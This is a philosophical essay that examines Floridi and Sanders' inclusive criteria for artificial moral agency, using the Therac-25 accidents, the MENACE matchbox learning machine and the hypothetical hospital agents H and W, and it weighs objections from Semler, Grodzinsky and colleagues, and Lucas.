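# Inclusive criteria for artificial moral agency: Floridi and Sanders, Sullins, and the charge of revisionism

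## What philosophers mean by a moral agent

In philosophy, a moral agent is an entity that can be the source of moral action, meaning that it can do right or wrong and not merely cause damage, as a falling rock can. Philosophers traditionally reserved the term for human beings, and normal adults remain the only example that almost everybody accepts. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed criteria that some machines could meet without consciousness, free will or a mind in the full sense, and in 2006 John Sullins proposed criteria for robots. Critics reply that such criteria change the meaning of "moral agent" and show nothing new about the machines. Judging that reply requires some idea of what the term meant before, and philosophers have used it in several senses.

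A real death helps make the question concrete. On 17 January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, prepared a cancer patient for treatment on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. The patient was due to receive a total of 86 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). The console displayed "beam ready", the operator pressed the B key, and the patient reported a burning feeling in the chest. Later that day a burn appeared over the whole treatment area, and in April the patient died of complications from the overdose. This account comes from Nancy Leveson's book *Safeware*, as relayed in *Software Can Kill*, a University of Washington lecture slide. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) counted six massive overdoses on these machines between June 1985 and January 1987.

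When a machine harms someone, it may have done wrong, it may have merely caused harm, as a flood does, or it may have been the tool of people who did wrong. Hardly anyone would say that the Therac-25 did wrong, and if there was wrongdoing, people did it. Leveson and Turner put most of the blame on software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practice, with operator error playing a part in some of the accidents.

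Suppose instead that the machine sets the dose itself, revises how it chooses doses as results come in, and one day gives a fatal dose that no engineer or physician foresaw. The "tool" answer looks weaker here, because the death may not trace back to any person's wrongdoing. In that case, whether the machine did wrong or nobody did depends on whether the machine is a moral agent.

Hospitals and lawmakers already face the related question of who pays when medical AI causes harm. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states the health care provider is liable when an AI tool harms a patient. Liability is less clear when the AI acts more independently and clinicians may not know why it made a decision. The American Medical Association wants to divide responsibility among physicians,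 developers and healthcare organizations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Neither arrangement makes the software itself liable. That could be because the software is not a moral agent, but it could equally be because a program has no money, so legal practice does not settle whether the software is a moral agent.

### Agents, patients and causes

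The counterpart of a moral agent is a moral patient, an entity that others can wrong or benefit in a way that matters morally. An infant is a clear example of a patient that is not an agent. Someone who carelessly drops an infant wrongs it, but an infant who scratches its father's eye has wronged nobody. Most people would say the same of a dog.

In *Moral agents*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haksar (1998) calls patients "moral recipients" and describes how moral theories differ on who they are. For Kantians, persons are the only agents and recipients, and cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians hold that we owe consideration to every being with feelings, so they count animals as recipients but not agents. Being an agent without being a recipient seems impossible to Haksar, "unless perhaps" one uses "moral agency" in a weak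 sense that includes robots and corporations.

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler sets out five ways in which the classes of moral agents and moral patients could relate, a scheme that goes back to Floridi and Sanders. The classes could be separate, partly overlap or be identical, or either one could fall wholly inside the other. The common view is that all agents are patients but not all patients are agents. Semler sees no immediately obvious reason why this must hold, and objects that assuming it from the start begs the question of what moral agency requires. This seems right as a point of method, though it does not show that there could be an agent nobody could wrong. What patienthood requires is also disputed, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several recent arguments that AI systems could be moral patients without being conscious.

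Moral agency builds on agency in general, which is the ability to act. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, separates actions from mere behaviour using the example of a man called John. John's fear of dehydration and his belief that milk will quench his thirst explain why he drinks milk, whereas sand getting into his eye explains why he blinks. Fears and beliefs like these are **intentional states**, meaning mental states that are about something. John's belief is intentional because it is directed at the milk, not because he holds it on purpose.

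By this measure, many creatures are agents but not moral agents. The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma contrasts dogs, which perform acts, with trees, which grow leaves without doing anything. Toddlers also act, but Semler argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that they are not moral agents because they do not yet have moral concepts such as wrongness.

A state is **phenomenally conscious** if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available to memory and reasoning. In Semler's example, a being with only access consciousness might scream and pull its hand off a hot stove while feeling nothing. Semler argues that intentional states, which are states about something, can also occur without phenomenal consciousness. A person can believe for years that Switzerland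 is a country, and use the belief when packing a passport, without the belief feeling like anything. When philosophers argue over whether a machine would have to be conscious to be a moral agent, they nearly always mean phenomenal consciousness.

**Responsibility**, finally, means being open to praise or blame that one deserves, which is different from causing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the standard example of a young child, who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for responsibility. An adult who meets those requirements may still not be to blame in a particular case, for instance if they flip a switch and set off an explosion that nobody had reason to expect. The operator at Yakima may well be another such case, since the console had given the signal to proceed. People also use "moral responsibility" in a different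 sense, to mean a duty, such as a country's responsibility to help its neighbour.

### Several senses of one term

Haksar defines moral agents as "those agents expected to meet the demands of morality". This expectation is moral rather than predictive. Brey points out that everyone knows people often behave badly but still holds them to the standard. Haksar adds that moral agents are accountable, have duties, and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson, a philosopher best known for work on responsibility, defines them as those who "can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters", and adds that they govern themselves and are answerable to others.

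Semler finds both definitions unclear at the same spot. Haksar does not specify whether a moral agent needs all the added features or only some of them. Watson leaves it open whether self-government and answerability are part of what moral agency is, or just things a person needs in order to be good at it. Going through these and other writers, Semler collects eight things the term can pick out:

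1. an entity that others expect to live up to moral standards;
2. one with moral obligations;
3. one that is accountable for what it does;
4. one open to moral praise and blame;
5. one with moral worth, that is, whose actions can earn it credit or discredit (an idea Semler takes from Nomy Arpaly);
6. one that handles moral matters competently;
7. one that is autonomous;
8. one that has to answer to others.

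Some of these overlap heavily. Watson explains accountability as answerability, which makes the third and the eighth nearly the same. Floridi and Sanders use "accountability" to mean only being the source of an action that can cause good or evil. They and Sullins also each define "autonomy" in their own way. Two philosophers can therefore agree that a machine is "accountable" but mean different things by the word.

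Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible. Almost everyone in the debate could accept the first part of this definition, but the second part requires more than Floridi and Sanders think necessary.

Even among humans and institutions, something can be a moral agent in one sense but not another. Haksar's Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two examples. People tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may punish it if that does some good, but nobody thinks the child deserves to suffer for what it did, as Stalin might. People also say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries, but the Fund is not the kind of thing that could suffer for its failures. In both cases, people address moral demands to something that, on Haksar's account, is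 not a moral agent in Kant's full sense, which is tied to desert.

Semler's thesis uses this sort of case to distinguish two types of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can commit moral wrongs ("deontic" means concerning duty and right and wrong). A *responsible* moral agent can also deserve blame for them. Ice that makes a pedestrian slip is neither. A child who punches a classmate is a deontic agent but not a responsible one. Semler puts psychopaths in the same group, assuming that they know which acts are wrong but cannot fully appreciate why that should matter to them.

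One objection is that children are simply less responsible, so no separate type of agent is necessary. Semler answers that although responsibility comes in degrees, someone either can or cannot appropriately be judged to have done wrong. Semler's example is a man who is coerced into stealing a coworker's dog, and who does wrong but is not to blame. The example supports less securely the claim that some creatures can do wrong but can never deserve blame. The thief is still a responsible adult in general, and a critic can say that this is why the word "wrong" applies to him at all. Semler rejects this reply because it makes a simpler capacity depend on a more sophisticated one. A critic who thinks that wrongdoing presupposes responsibility will not see this as a problem, and will say that telling a child "that was wrong" is a way of teaching. Semler's better evidence is that people also judge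 psychopaths to have done wrong, even though they have no hope of teaching them.

### Why machines pull the senses apart

When people call an ordinary adult a "moral agent", they can mean any of the eight senses without anybody noticing, because an adult who fits one sense normally fits the others. Brey's account of the standard conception explains why. Adults can reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions. Others therefore think they ought to, and hold them responsible when they do not, because they could and should have.

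A machine may meet one of these conditions without meeting the next. The imagined dosing system might weigh risks to patients better than most physicians do, which goes some way towards Watson's competence. A hospital will certainly demand that its output meet a standard, but that may be only the kind of demand one makes of a clock. Blame is harder still to make sense of, at least if the system has no feelings, since Himma holds that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel such things as pride and shame. Two people could therefore both be right about how the system works and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because one has competence in mind and the other blame.

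Semler warns against generalizing too readily from humans. Features that are sufficient for moral agency in people may not be necessary for it in general, and features that merely accompany it in people, perhaps including moral emotions, may not be part of it at all. The concept can also be made too broad. Computer scientists often call software an "agent", and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the substantial sense of "artificial moral agent" from a less demanding one, borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of rights and responsibility do not arise. Moving from that sense to the substantial one without argument would count much ordinary software as moral agents.

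Haksar separates disputes over the standard for moral agency from disputes over the facts. Suppose one person denies that robots are moral agents because they have no inner life. Someone who replies that an inner life is not essential is disputing the standard. Someone who agrees that it is essential but expects engineers to build robots that have one is disputing the facts. In a 2020 survey of the literature, which Semler quotes, Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe suspect that many of the rival proposals conflict much less than their defenders assume, because the defenders have different concepts in mind.

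There are two competing answers to the question about the dosing machine. According to the inclusive answer, which Floridi and Sanders give in one version and Sullins in another, an entity can be a moral agent because of its observable behavior and the good or evil it can cause, whether or not it has a mind. According to the strict answer, it must also be capable of intentional action, understand morality and respond to moral reasons, and some who give this answer add that it must be conscious.

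## Floridi and Sanders on what makes a system an agent

Floridi and Sanders arrive at inclusive criteria for moral agency by first defining an agent of any kind, then adding one short condition that makes an agent a moral agent. Nearly all of their argument concerns the conditions for agency, because a machine that meets them has only the short condition left to meet. On the more familiar account, which Brey describes, an agent needs intentional states, such as John's belief that milk will quench his thirst. Floridi and Sanders leave out such states and consider only what an observer can record. They named the conditions in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), and Floridi restated them as part of a wider theory in *The Ethics of Information* (2013).

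### Why they do not simply define the word

Chemists can define a compound exactly, but nobody has found generally accepted necessary and sufficient conditions for being alive, intelligent or an agent, though everyone has a rough idea of what these terms mean. Some philosophers keep adjusting the conditions, while others decide that the thing itself is fuzzy and rely on examples. Floridi thinks both groups overlook the need to choose which features to attend to before defining anything. Biologists class whales as mammals because of the features they look at, and few people object because few dispute that choice of features. No choice of features for "agent" has won general acceptance, so people who disagree about what counts as one may be looking at different features.

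Floridi takes Alan Turing's test as the model for what to do instead. In 1950 Turing declined to define intelligence. He specified a setting, a typed conversation through a computer interface with response times taken into account, and stated what a machine would have to do in it to count as intelligent. Changing the setting changes the test. The Loebner competition, a later version, has its own question format and scores over repeated trials. It also lets chatbots compete, which Floridi thinks Turing's original setting would not have allowed. Floridi calls the result an "effective characterization", to distinguish it from a definition that holds regardless of what one observes.

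### Observables, levels and states

The method comes from a branch of computer science in which people describe a system by listing the variables they care about and ignoring the rest. An **observable** is a variable with a type (the kind of value it can take), together with a statement of the feature it stands for. For Alice's telephone number, the type is natural numbers and the feature is the number that reaches Alice. An observable doesn't have to be something anyone can see. The address of Hercule Poirot, who does not exist, can be one. A **level of abstraction** is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Describing a system at one level produces a model of it, and a different level produces a different model.

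Floridi illustrates this with a conversation overheard at a party. Alice, a collector, says that "it" has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Bob, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carol, an economist, talks about fuel consumption and market value. They are probably discussing a car. They don't contradict each other, because Alice is using an owner's level, Bob a mechanic's and Carol an insurer's. If Dave joins in and attends to everything that Alice and Bob attend to, his level includes theirs. The more inclusive level is called the *lower* one, and the less inclusive the *higher*.

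What counts as present can also vary with the level of abstraction. An old security sensor detects only movement, so a swinging branch sets off the alarm. A newer sensor responds only when it detects both movement and infrared radiation. A cat in the garden is therefore present for both sensors, a stone for neither, and the same swinging branch only for the old one.

Agents act, so the method also has to describe change. A system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition takes the system from one state to another. Formally, a system is a non-empty set *S* of states together with a family of transitions, each a relation on *S*. A transition is *external* if it takes input from the environment or yields output, and *internal* otherwise.

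Whether a change counts as internal or external also depends on the level of abstraction. Suppose an observer records a car's speed but not the time, the position of the accelerator pedal or the petrol consumption. When the car accelerates to 60 miles per hour, the observer has recorded no input, so the acceleration counts as internal. If the observer also records the pedal's position, the same acceleration counts as external, because it is a response to the driver's foot.

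### The earthquake and the three criteria

Everybody agrees that human beings are agents, so Floridi asks what would make Alice one, leaving morality aside. The starting level is very sparse. At that level, an agent is a system within an environment that initiates a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power on the environment over time. Alice passes, and so does an earthquake. Since an earthquake can hardly count as an agent, Floridi concludes that the level leaves out too much, and adds observables for three properties:

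- **Interactivity.** The system and its environment can act on each other, as when a program takes input and gives output.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without the change being a direct response to interaction. It therefore needs at least two states and some internal transitions.
- **Adaptability.** The system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it learns from experience how to operate.

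A swinging pendulum is autonomous in this sense, which is unrelated to living by principles of one's own. Adaptable systems include programs that learn to spot fraudulent credit-card transactions and vehicles that learn to drive on public roads. An earthquake is presumably not adaptable, since the buildings it knocks down do not change the rule by which it shakes the ground.

To show what each of the three properties contributes, Floridi goes through all eight combinations at a single level of abstraction, that of someone watching through an ordinary video camera for about 30 seconds. The observer may not use touch, background knowledge or anything that takes longer to appear.

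| Seen through the camera | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no | no |
| (no example) | no | no | yes |
| Pendulum | no | yes | no |
| Solar system | no | yes | yes |
| Postbox, mill | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| Juggernaut | yes | yes | no |
| Alice | yes | yes | yes |

The juggernaut is the huge vehicle that carries a statue of the god Vishnu in an annual procession, and by extension any massive, unstoppable force. Alice is the only agent in the table because only she has all three properties. The rock's classification depends on what the camera can observe. A rock reflects light, but that would count as interaction only at a much finer level of abstraction. Its erosion would also make it interactive if the observer could watch for centuries.

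Some rows do not fit the definitions. Floridi defines adaptability as a change of rules brought about by the system's interactions, yet the table lists the solar system as adaptable but not interactive. The abstract of the 2004 paper defines adaptability more loosely, as the "ability to change the 'transition rules' by which state is changed", with no mention of interactions. The solar system might meet that wording, but the definition in the body of the paper requires interactions, as the book's does. In any case, it is hard to say which of its rules the solar system changes in half a minute, or how 30 seconds of video could reveal a thermostat revising its own rules. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, criticizes how Floridi and Sanders use the three properties and sets out a fuller table of how they relate, to suggest where the connections need strengthening.

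Someone could fix these faults in the examples without giving up the criteria. The distinction between a change of state and a change of rule matters more, because it separates the juggernaut from Alice.

### The matchbox machine

Floridi explains that line with MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, a machine made of matchboxes. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, described it in 1961. It learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing many games.

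MENACE plays O and moves first. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which O has a choice of squares, counting rotations and mirror images as the same position. Each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each square O could take. When it is O's turn, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and puts an O on the square that matches its colour. The opponent then plays X, and the operator moves on to the next box. O makes at most five moves in a game, and the fifth is forced, so a game uses at most four boxes.

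MENACE learns after each game. If it lost, the operator removes the bead that came out of each box. For each of those beads, the operator instead returns two of the same colour after a draw and four after a win. Suppose a box held four red, four green and four blue beads, and red came out. The chance of drawing red was 4 in 12 (33%). The next time this position arises, it will be 3 in 11 (27%) after a loss, 5 in 13 (38%) after a draw and 7 in 15 (47%) after a win. Moves that tend to end in defeat gradually disappear from the boxes. After enough games, according to Floridi, drawing a bead at random can no longer produce a losing move.

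Whether this collection of boxes is an agent depends, on Floridi's account, on the level:

- At the **single-game level**, the observer sees the board at each turn and the result of one game. MENACE is interactive, because X's moves are its input and its own moves are its output. It is autonomous, because the position on the board does not fix what it will do next. It is not adaptable, because one game cannot show a change in how it plays. So it is not an agent.
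- At the **tournament level**, the observer sees a long series of games and their results. Ordinary statistics now show that MENACE's way of playing changes. It has all three properties and is an agent.
- At the **system level**, the observer also sees the boxes, the beads and the written instructions. MENACE is still interactive and autonomous, but it is no longer adaptable. What looked like a new rule is only a new number of beads, which the operator has adjusted according to an instruction that never changes. At this level it is not an agent.

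Symbols make the last step plainer. Let *b* be the position on the board, and let *B* be the contents of all the boxes. The chance that MENACE makes the move *m* is

P(*m* | *b*, *B*) = (beads for *m* in the box for *b*) / (all beads in the box for *b*).

An observer at the tournament level cannot see *B*. That observer sees the chance of *m* in position *b* rise from 33% early on to 47% later, and concludes that the rule has changed. At the system level *B* is part of the state, so the formula stays the same from the first game to the last and only *B* varies.

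The same reasoning applies beyond matchboxes. An observer with enough access can count whatever a program changes when it learns, whether beads or the weights of a neural network, as part of the program's state and treat the rest as a fixed rule. So it seems that any learning machine would stop being adaptable at a low enough level of abstraction.

Floridi does not apply the reasoning consistently. In a note to the definition of adaptability, he writes that if a system stores its transition rules in its internal state, where the observer can discern them, then adaptability "may follow" from the other two properties. This is presumably because such a system changes its rules whenever it changes the relevant part of its state. MENACE's matchboxes store its rules in this way. According to the note, an observer who looks into the boxes should therefore find MENACE adaptable, but the official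 verdict is that it is not adaptable for that observer.

Counting MENACE as autonomous also takes a charitable reading. After its opening move, MENACE moves only when X has moved, so each of its later moves is, in the plain sense, a response to interaction. Floridi calls it autonomous because its next move looks non-deterministic to the observer. This is a weaker property than changing state without a stimulus, and a pair of dice thrown on request would have it.

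### Agency and what the observer does not know

Floridi regards the matchbox example as vital for understanding current software. Early computer users could read a program's code and inspect its whole state. Today's users click on an icon and have no access to the code, so a level of abstraction that hides it is appropriate for them. For example, a spam filter that learns which messages its owner wants is an agent to someone who sees all the incoming and filtered mail but not the algorithm, whereas someone who reads the code sees that the filter is following rules.

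This has an odd consequence. Suppose the company publishes the code, and one customer studies it while another does not. The filter treats both customers' mail exactly as before, but it is now an agent only for the customer who hasn't studied the code. "Agent" begins to look like a word for something whose workings the speaker does not know. Floridi's own wording encourages this suspicion. In the passage on the system level, he says the evolution of MENACE's rule "seemed" to happen until the code "revealed" otherwise, which is how one describes an illusion. His evidence that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had some independence from its makers is that the programmers could not explain in chess terms how it played.

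The classification changes even more in another of Floridi's examples, SmartPaint. This is a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates in a way that may lead to fractures, so engineers can measure the paint to learn when repairs are due. If an observer records only the electrical properties, they seem to change for no reason, and the paint counts as autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer also records the vibrations, the paint counts as an agent. If the observer then adds a model of how the paint works, it no longer counts as an agent.

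It is hard to find support for calling the paint an agent at any of these levels. The vibrations alter its state, but nothing in the example alters the rule that connects vibrations to electrical properties, and adaptability requires a change of rule. Floridi also treats a very similar case differently. A thermostat that changes colour in response to unrecorded conditions counts as autonomous, but once the observer records those conditions as input, it becomes interactive and loses its autonomy. The paint undergoes the same change of level, yet it is classed as an agent. Lucas calls the examples "particularly problematic", which is a fair description of this one.

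The problem comes from the criteria, though, so better examples would not remove it. Once an observer has seen the environment affect a system, closer observation will not undo the finding that the system is interactive. But autonomy and adaptability, as Floridi applies them, depend partly on what the observer has failed to find. A system is autonomous if no recorded input accounts for some of its changes, and adaptable if no recorded part of its state accounts for the change in its behaviour. An observer who records more may find the missing cause, so moving to a lower level of abstraction can take agency away from a system that has not changed.

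Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the method of levels of abstraction but use it to argue against the conclusion that Floridi and Sanders drew from it. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's. They imagine a program controlled by a table and ask whether, and how far, the program can modify the table. If it cannot modify the table at all, the designer can tell the program from a human being by looking at the table, even if the user cannot. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

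Grodzinsky and colleagues then consider a program that can modify the whole table, has what they call learning\* and intentionality\*, and meets every condition Floridi and Sanders set. Here they claim only that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility". This more modest conclusion does not by itself count against the machine's agency, since Floridi also says that creators remain responsible. The argument from the fixed table does not apply to MENACE either, because MENACE's beads change with every game. Grodzinsky and colleagues do show that there is a definite alternative to the user's level, and that people who work on software have good reason to use it.

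The disagreement was never about the method itself. According to Demir (2012), in the collection of critical essays *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, the same three writers later added a third level for society's point of view. They applied the scheme to cloud computing and quantum computing, and concluded that Floridi's ethics could probably handle both.

### Floridi's replies

Floridi denies that any of this makes agency a matter of opinion. Alice is tall next to Bob and not tall next to a basketball player, but her height is the same in both cases. Floridi calls this kind of dependence relationism and reserves "relativism" for the view that anything goes. Some critics object that a thing cannot have value in itself if the property that gives it value depends on a level. Floridi answers that studying water chemically does not make it subjective or accidental that water is H₂O.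 A level gives access to what a system really offers an observer.

This is a good answer to the charge of subjectivity, since two people who watch the same tournament and use the same statistics will correctly agree that MENACE plays differently at the end. But water is a poor parallel for agency. A physicist who goes below the level of chemistry learns more about H₂O and never discovers that there was none in the glass, whereas an observer who goes below the tournament level discovers, on Floridi's own account, that MENACE is not an agent. Height is a closer comparison because that verdict can also change, but it changes with the people standing next to Alice, not with how much one knows about her.

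Floridi holds that a level of abstraction can be right only for a given purpose, and concedes that, for agents, the reason for adopting a level "needs to be justified". In the discussion of commercial programs, the reason for adopting the level at which learning software is an agent is that users cannot read the code. That is a weak basis for a moral category, because it would let the terms of a software licence determine whether a product is an agent. A level that leaves out the code also suits some purposes much better than others. It would not have suited the people who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, because they wanted to know what had gone wrong and much of the answer lay in the software.

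Floridi's book contains the material for a better justification. Floridi writes that two analyses are comparable only if they share a level of abstraction, and that the right level for moral agency must be one at which Alice qualifies. Since nobody can read Alice's code, a fair comparison between her and a machine must use only what an observer can record about both, which excludes the machine's code.

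This is the strongest argument for the tournament level, and it explains why hiding the boxes need not be arbitrary. Still, a fair comparison need not be informative about everything. Someone who tastes two wines blind can judge their taste fairly, but would be foolish to keep the labels covered when the question is where the wines came from. Floridi and the critics disagree about whether agency is more like the taste or the origin, and the demand for a shared level does not settle that.

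Lucas objects to the choice of level on different grounds, denying that any level is natural. Lucas also finds the level that Floridi and Sanders adopt for moral agents too artificial and too simple. The denial has some force against the book, where Floridi introduces MENACE as an agent at one level but not at another, "equally natural" one. If equally natural levels lead to opposite verdicts, naturalness cannot help anyone choose between them. But Floridi can drop the word "natural" and justify the choice by its purpose alone. Demir, who edited the volume containing Lucas's chapter, reports that Floridi thinks the chapter depends on serious misunderstandings and is "beyond repair". Demir still values it for sending readers back to the original arguments.

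Some critics say that a machine may be autonomous at some level but not "writ large", and Floridi challenges them to produce a better level. Floridi adds that explaining autonomy through freedom or intentionality explains something obscure by something more obscure. Critics who hold stricter accounts will reject that description of their concepts. Grodzinsky and colleagues can accept the challenge, because the designer's view is a definite level and their argument about fixed tables does not depend on freedom.

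Floridi also replies that even if levels of abstraction may vary, most things are not agents at any level. Otherwise, he says, we might end up discussing the moral accountability of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to the kitchen wall. People would indeed never seriously claim that most things are agents, but it is less clear that the three criteria rule this out.

An observer could watch the rock for ten thousand years, recording its outline and the rainfall but not the temperature or the cracks inside it. The rock diverts the rain and the rain wears away the rock, so the rock is interactive. Unrecorded frost makes pieces fall off on dry days, so it is autonomous. Past rain has widened the cracks, so the same amount of rain now removes more stone than it once did, and the rock appears to be adaptable. Floridi would surely answer that nobody has a good reason to look at a rock in that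 way. That is sensible, but it means that the purpose, rather than the criteria, excludes the rock. The claim that most things are not agents at any level therefore depends on the appeal to purposes and cannot support it.

Floridi replies that even if we found a level of abstraction at which a machine's behaviour was plainly the work of its designer, it would be hasty to infer that the machine is not a moral agent. By the same reasoning, neuroscience might one day force us to conclude that there are no moral agents at all. Followers of Hobbes think science will eventually model a person as a system of states and transition rules, while their opponents think this is impossible in principle. Floridi doubts that all the relevant observables in a human being have a mathematical form, but the argument requires only that such a model be possible. If knowing the mechanism destroyed agency, people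 would be agents only for as long as neuroscience was incomplete, which hardly anyone believes.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a machine cannot be an agent simply because we know how it works. It is less effective against Grodzinsky and colleagues, who can point out that a designer wrote the program's table but not Alice's brain. This difference concerns who made the mechanism, so no advance in neuroscience would remove it. Their point weakens as the machine learns more, since the beads in MENACE's boxes at the end of a tournament depend a good deal on the opponents it has played.

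The reply also creates a problem for Floridi. He holds that MENACE is not an agent once its boxes are open, because an observer can then see its changing behaviour as the effect of a fixed rule. If a complete neuroscience described Alice in the same way, she would not be an agent at that level either. Floridi could accept this and say that she would remain an agent at the ordinary level, which is the one that matters for living with her. But then the ordinary level determines whether she is an agent, and the verdict at the system level looks like a mistake about what adaptability is.

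The note about stored rules already suggests a simple correction, which is to call a system adaptable whenever experience changes how it responds, whether or not the observer can see what produces the change. MENACE would then be an agent with its boxes open or shut, the spam filter would remain one after its code was published, and Alice would remain one even if neuroscience explained how she learns. SmartPaint would rightly be excluded, because it always responds to a given vibration in the same way. But the matchboxes would then be an agent without qualification, rather than only from a certain point of view. Readers who find that absurd will suspect that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability were never enough for agency.

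## Floridi and Sanders on moral agency without a mind

Floridi wants to widen the class of moral agents partly because philosophers have widened the class of moral patients. Since the 1960s, environmental ethicists have argued that animals, plants and whole landscapes deserve consideration for their own sake. Meanwhile, secular thinkers stopped counting gods and other supernatural beings as agents, which left only human beings. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi links this growing gap between patients and agents to an enormous increase in the responsibility that falls on each individual.

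Semler's scheme takes from Floridi and Sanders five possible relations between the class of moral agents and the class of moral patients. Floridi takes only two of them seriously. He finds what he calls the standard view, that agents and patients are the same class, in Kant and many Christian ethicists. Environmental ethicists tend to hold that every agent is a patient but some patients, such as animals, are not agents. Floridi calls it "utterly unrealistic" to suppose that the classes share no members.

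If the classes of moral agents and moral patients merely overlapped, or if every patient were an agent but some agents were not patients, there would have to be an agent that nobody could wrong or benefit. The only example Floridi can think of is something like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but is never affected by it, and he doubts that such a being could help guide human conduct. He thinks that everything that exists deserves at least a little respect, which would make every agent a patient. The open question is how large the class of agents should be.

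Business ethicists had already enlarged the class of moral agents by including companies and governments. Floridi thinks they did not go far enough, because they still required a moral agent to be a single agent and to consist of identifiable human beings. The first requirement leaves out harm that emerges from many small interactions among separate parties, and the second leaves out machines that act independently of the engineers who built them.

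In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Floridi and Sanders had already named the harm that such machines do "artificial evil". They added it to the two kinds of evil that philosophers usually distinguish, moral evil, which responsible people do, and natural evil, such as floods and disease. One of their examples is a computer-based monitor that restarts during surgery because its software is not fully compatible with other programs in use. An obvious objection is that this is ordinary moral evil, done indirectly by engineers. They accept the objection for things like pollution, which merely extend what people do. For software that runs itself, they prefer to compare the makers to parents, who may share some of the blame for a child's misdeeds but do not normally inherit the guilt.

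The monitor is a poor example of their own category. Nothing suggests that it learned anything, and somebody presumably installed incompatible software, so the case looks much more like the Therac-25 than like a grown-up child. The comparison with parents is more plausible for a system that has changed considerably since it left its makers.

### Good and evil as the criterion

Floridi uses the term *morally qualifiable* for actions that can bring about moral good or moral evil, and for no others. Any agent that can perform an action of this kind is a moral agent, and an agent that cannot is not one. An agent is defined as a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, so a moral agent needs neither free will nor an understanding of good and evil. Floridi and Sanders call this "mindless morality". Floridi adds that the criterion does not settle how to judge a particular agent, which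 might still depend on the outcomes of its actions or on its intentions and principles.

The words "moral evil" could make this definition circular. If moral evil is evil for which somebody is responsible, a reader must know whether a machine is a moral agent before deciding whether it has caused any. Floridi and Sanders's 2001 paper offers a way to avoid this circularity by defining evil from the patient's side. An action is evil if it can damage the patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily, whatever initiated it. An earthquake does evil in this sense, and the only reason it is not a moral agent is that it is not an agent. The definition must therefore rely entirely on interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to distinguish machines from disasters.

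By 2013 Floridi had a more ambitious account of good and evil. On this account, an action is morally qualifiable if it decreases or increases metaphysical entropy in the infosphere, which is everything that exists, described as information. Metaphysical entropy means the destruction, corruption or impoverishment of anything that exists, and has nothing to do with heat. Floridi draws here on a view he finds in Plato and Spinoza, that being and goodness are two sides of the same thing, so damaging what exists always does some harm.

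Critics object that a human being would then be worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi replies that everything has some minimal value, which other considerations can override, and that things can all have value without having equal value. Similarly, all physical objects take up space but differ in size.

The entropy account defines who or what can be a victim. Under it, wiping an archive that nobody alive will ever consult can be evil even though no one suffers. The case for artificial moral agents doesn't depend on that account. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders speak simply of actions "for good or evil", and their best-known example needs only the assumption that killing a hospital patient is bad and curing her is good.

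Taken literally, the entropy account weakens the criterion. Almost anything an agent does will preserve, improve or destroy something, so almost every agent would be a moral agent, yet Floridi says that many artificial agents are not. In the book, MENACE, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, has no moral significance until Floridi puts something like it inside a commercial computer game, where it can cheat a player out of a decent opponent. Here Floridi reasons like someone who has ordinary harms and benefits in mind, so a reader can reject the metaphysics and still take the argument for mindless morality seriously.

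### The case of H and W

Floridi asks the reader to imagine watching two hospital agents, H and W, through a security camera that reveals how interactive, autonomous and adaptable they are. Both record data about the patient's health, adjust the room temperature using old and new information, and revise their procedures as treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program, but Floridi does not say which.

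The argument runs as follows:

1. A system is an agent if, at the level of abstraction in use, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
2. At the level of the camera, H and W are interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
3. So H and W are agents.
4. An agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of morally qualifiable action.
5. H killed the patient and W cured her, and both actions are morally qualifiable.
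6. So H and W are moral agents.
7. Either H or W is artificial.
8. So at least one artificial agent is a moral agent.

The steps are valid, and none of them depends on the viewer being unable to tell the human from the machine. The video is therefore unnecessary for anyone who accepts premise 4 and will not persuade anyone who rejects it. But Floridi also uses the viewer's ignorance in a separate argument, modelled on Turing's test. Floridi asks whether the reader could identify the human agent, and says that a reader who could not will agree that the class of moral agents must include artificial ones. Alice is a moral agent, so the right level must be one at which she counts as one. At the camera's level nobody can distinguish her from the program, so the program counts too.

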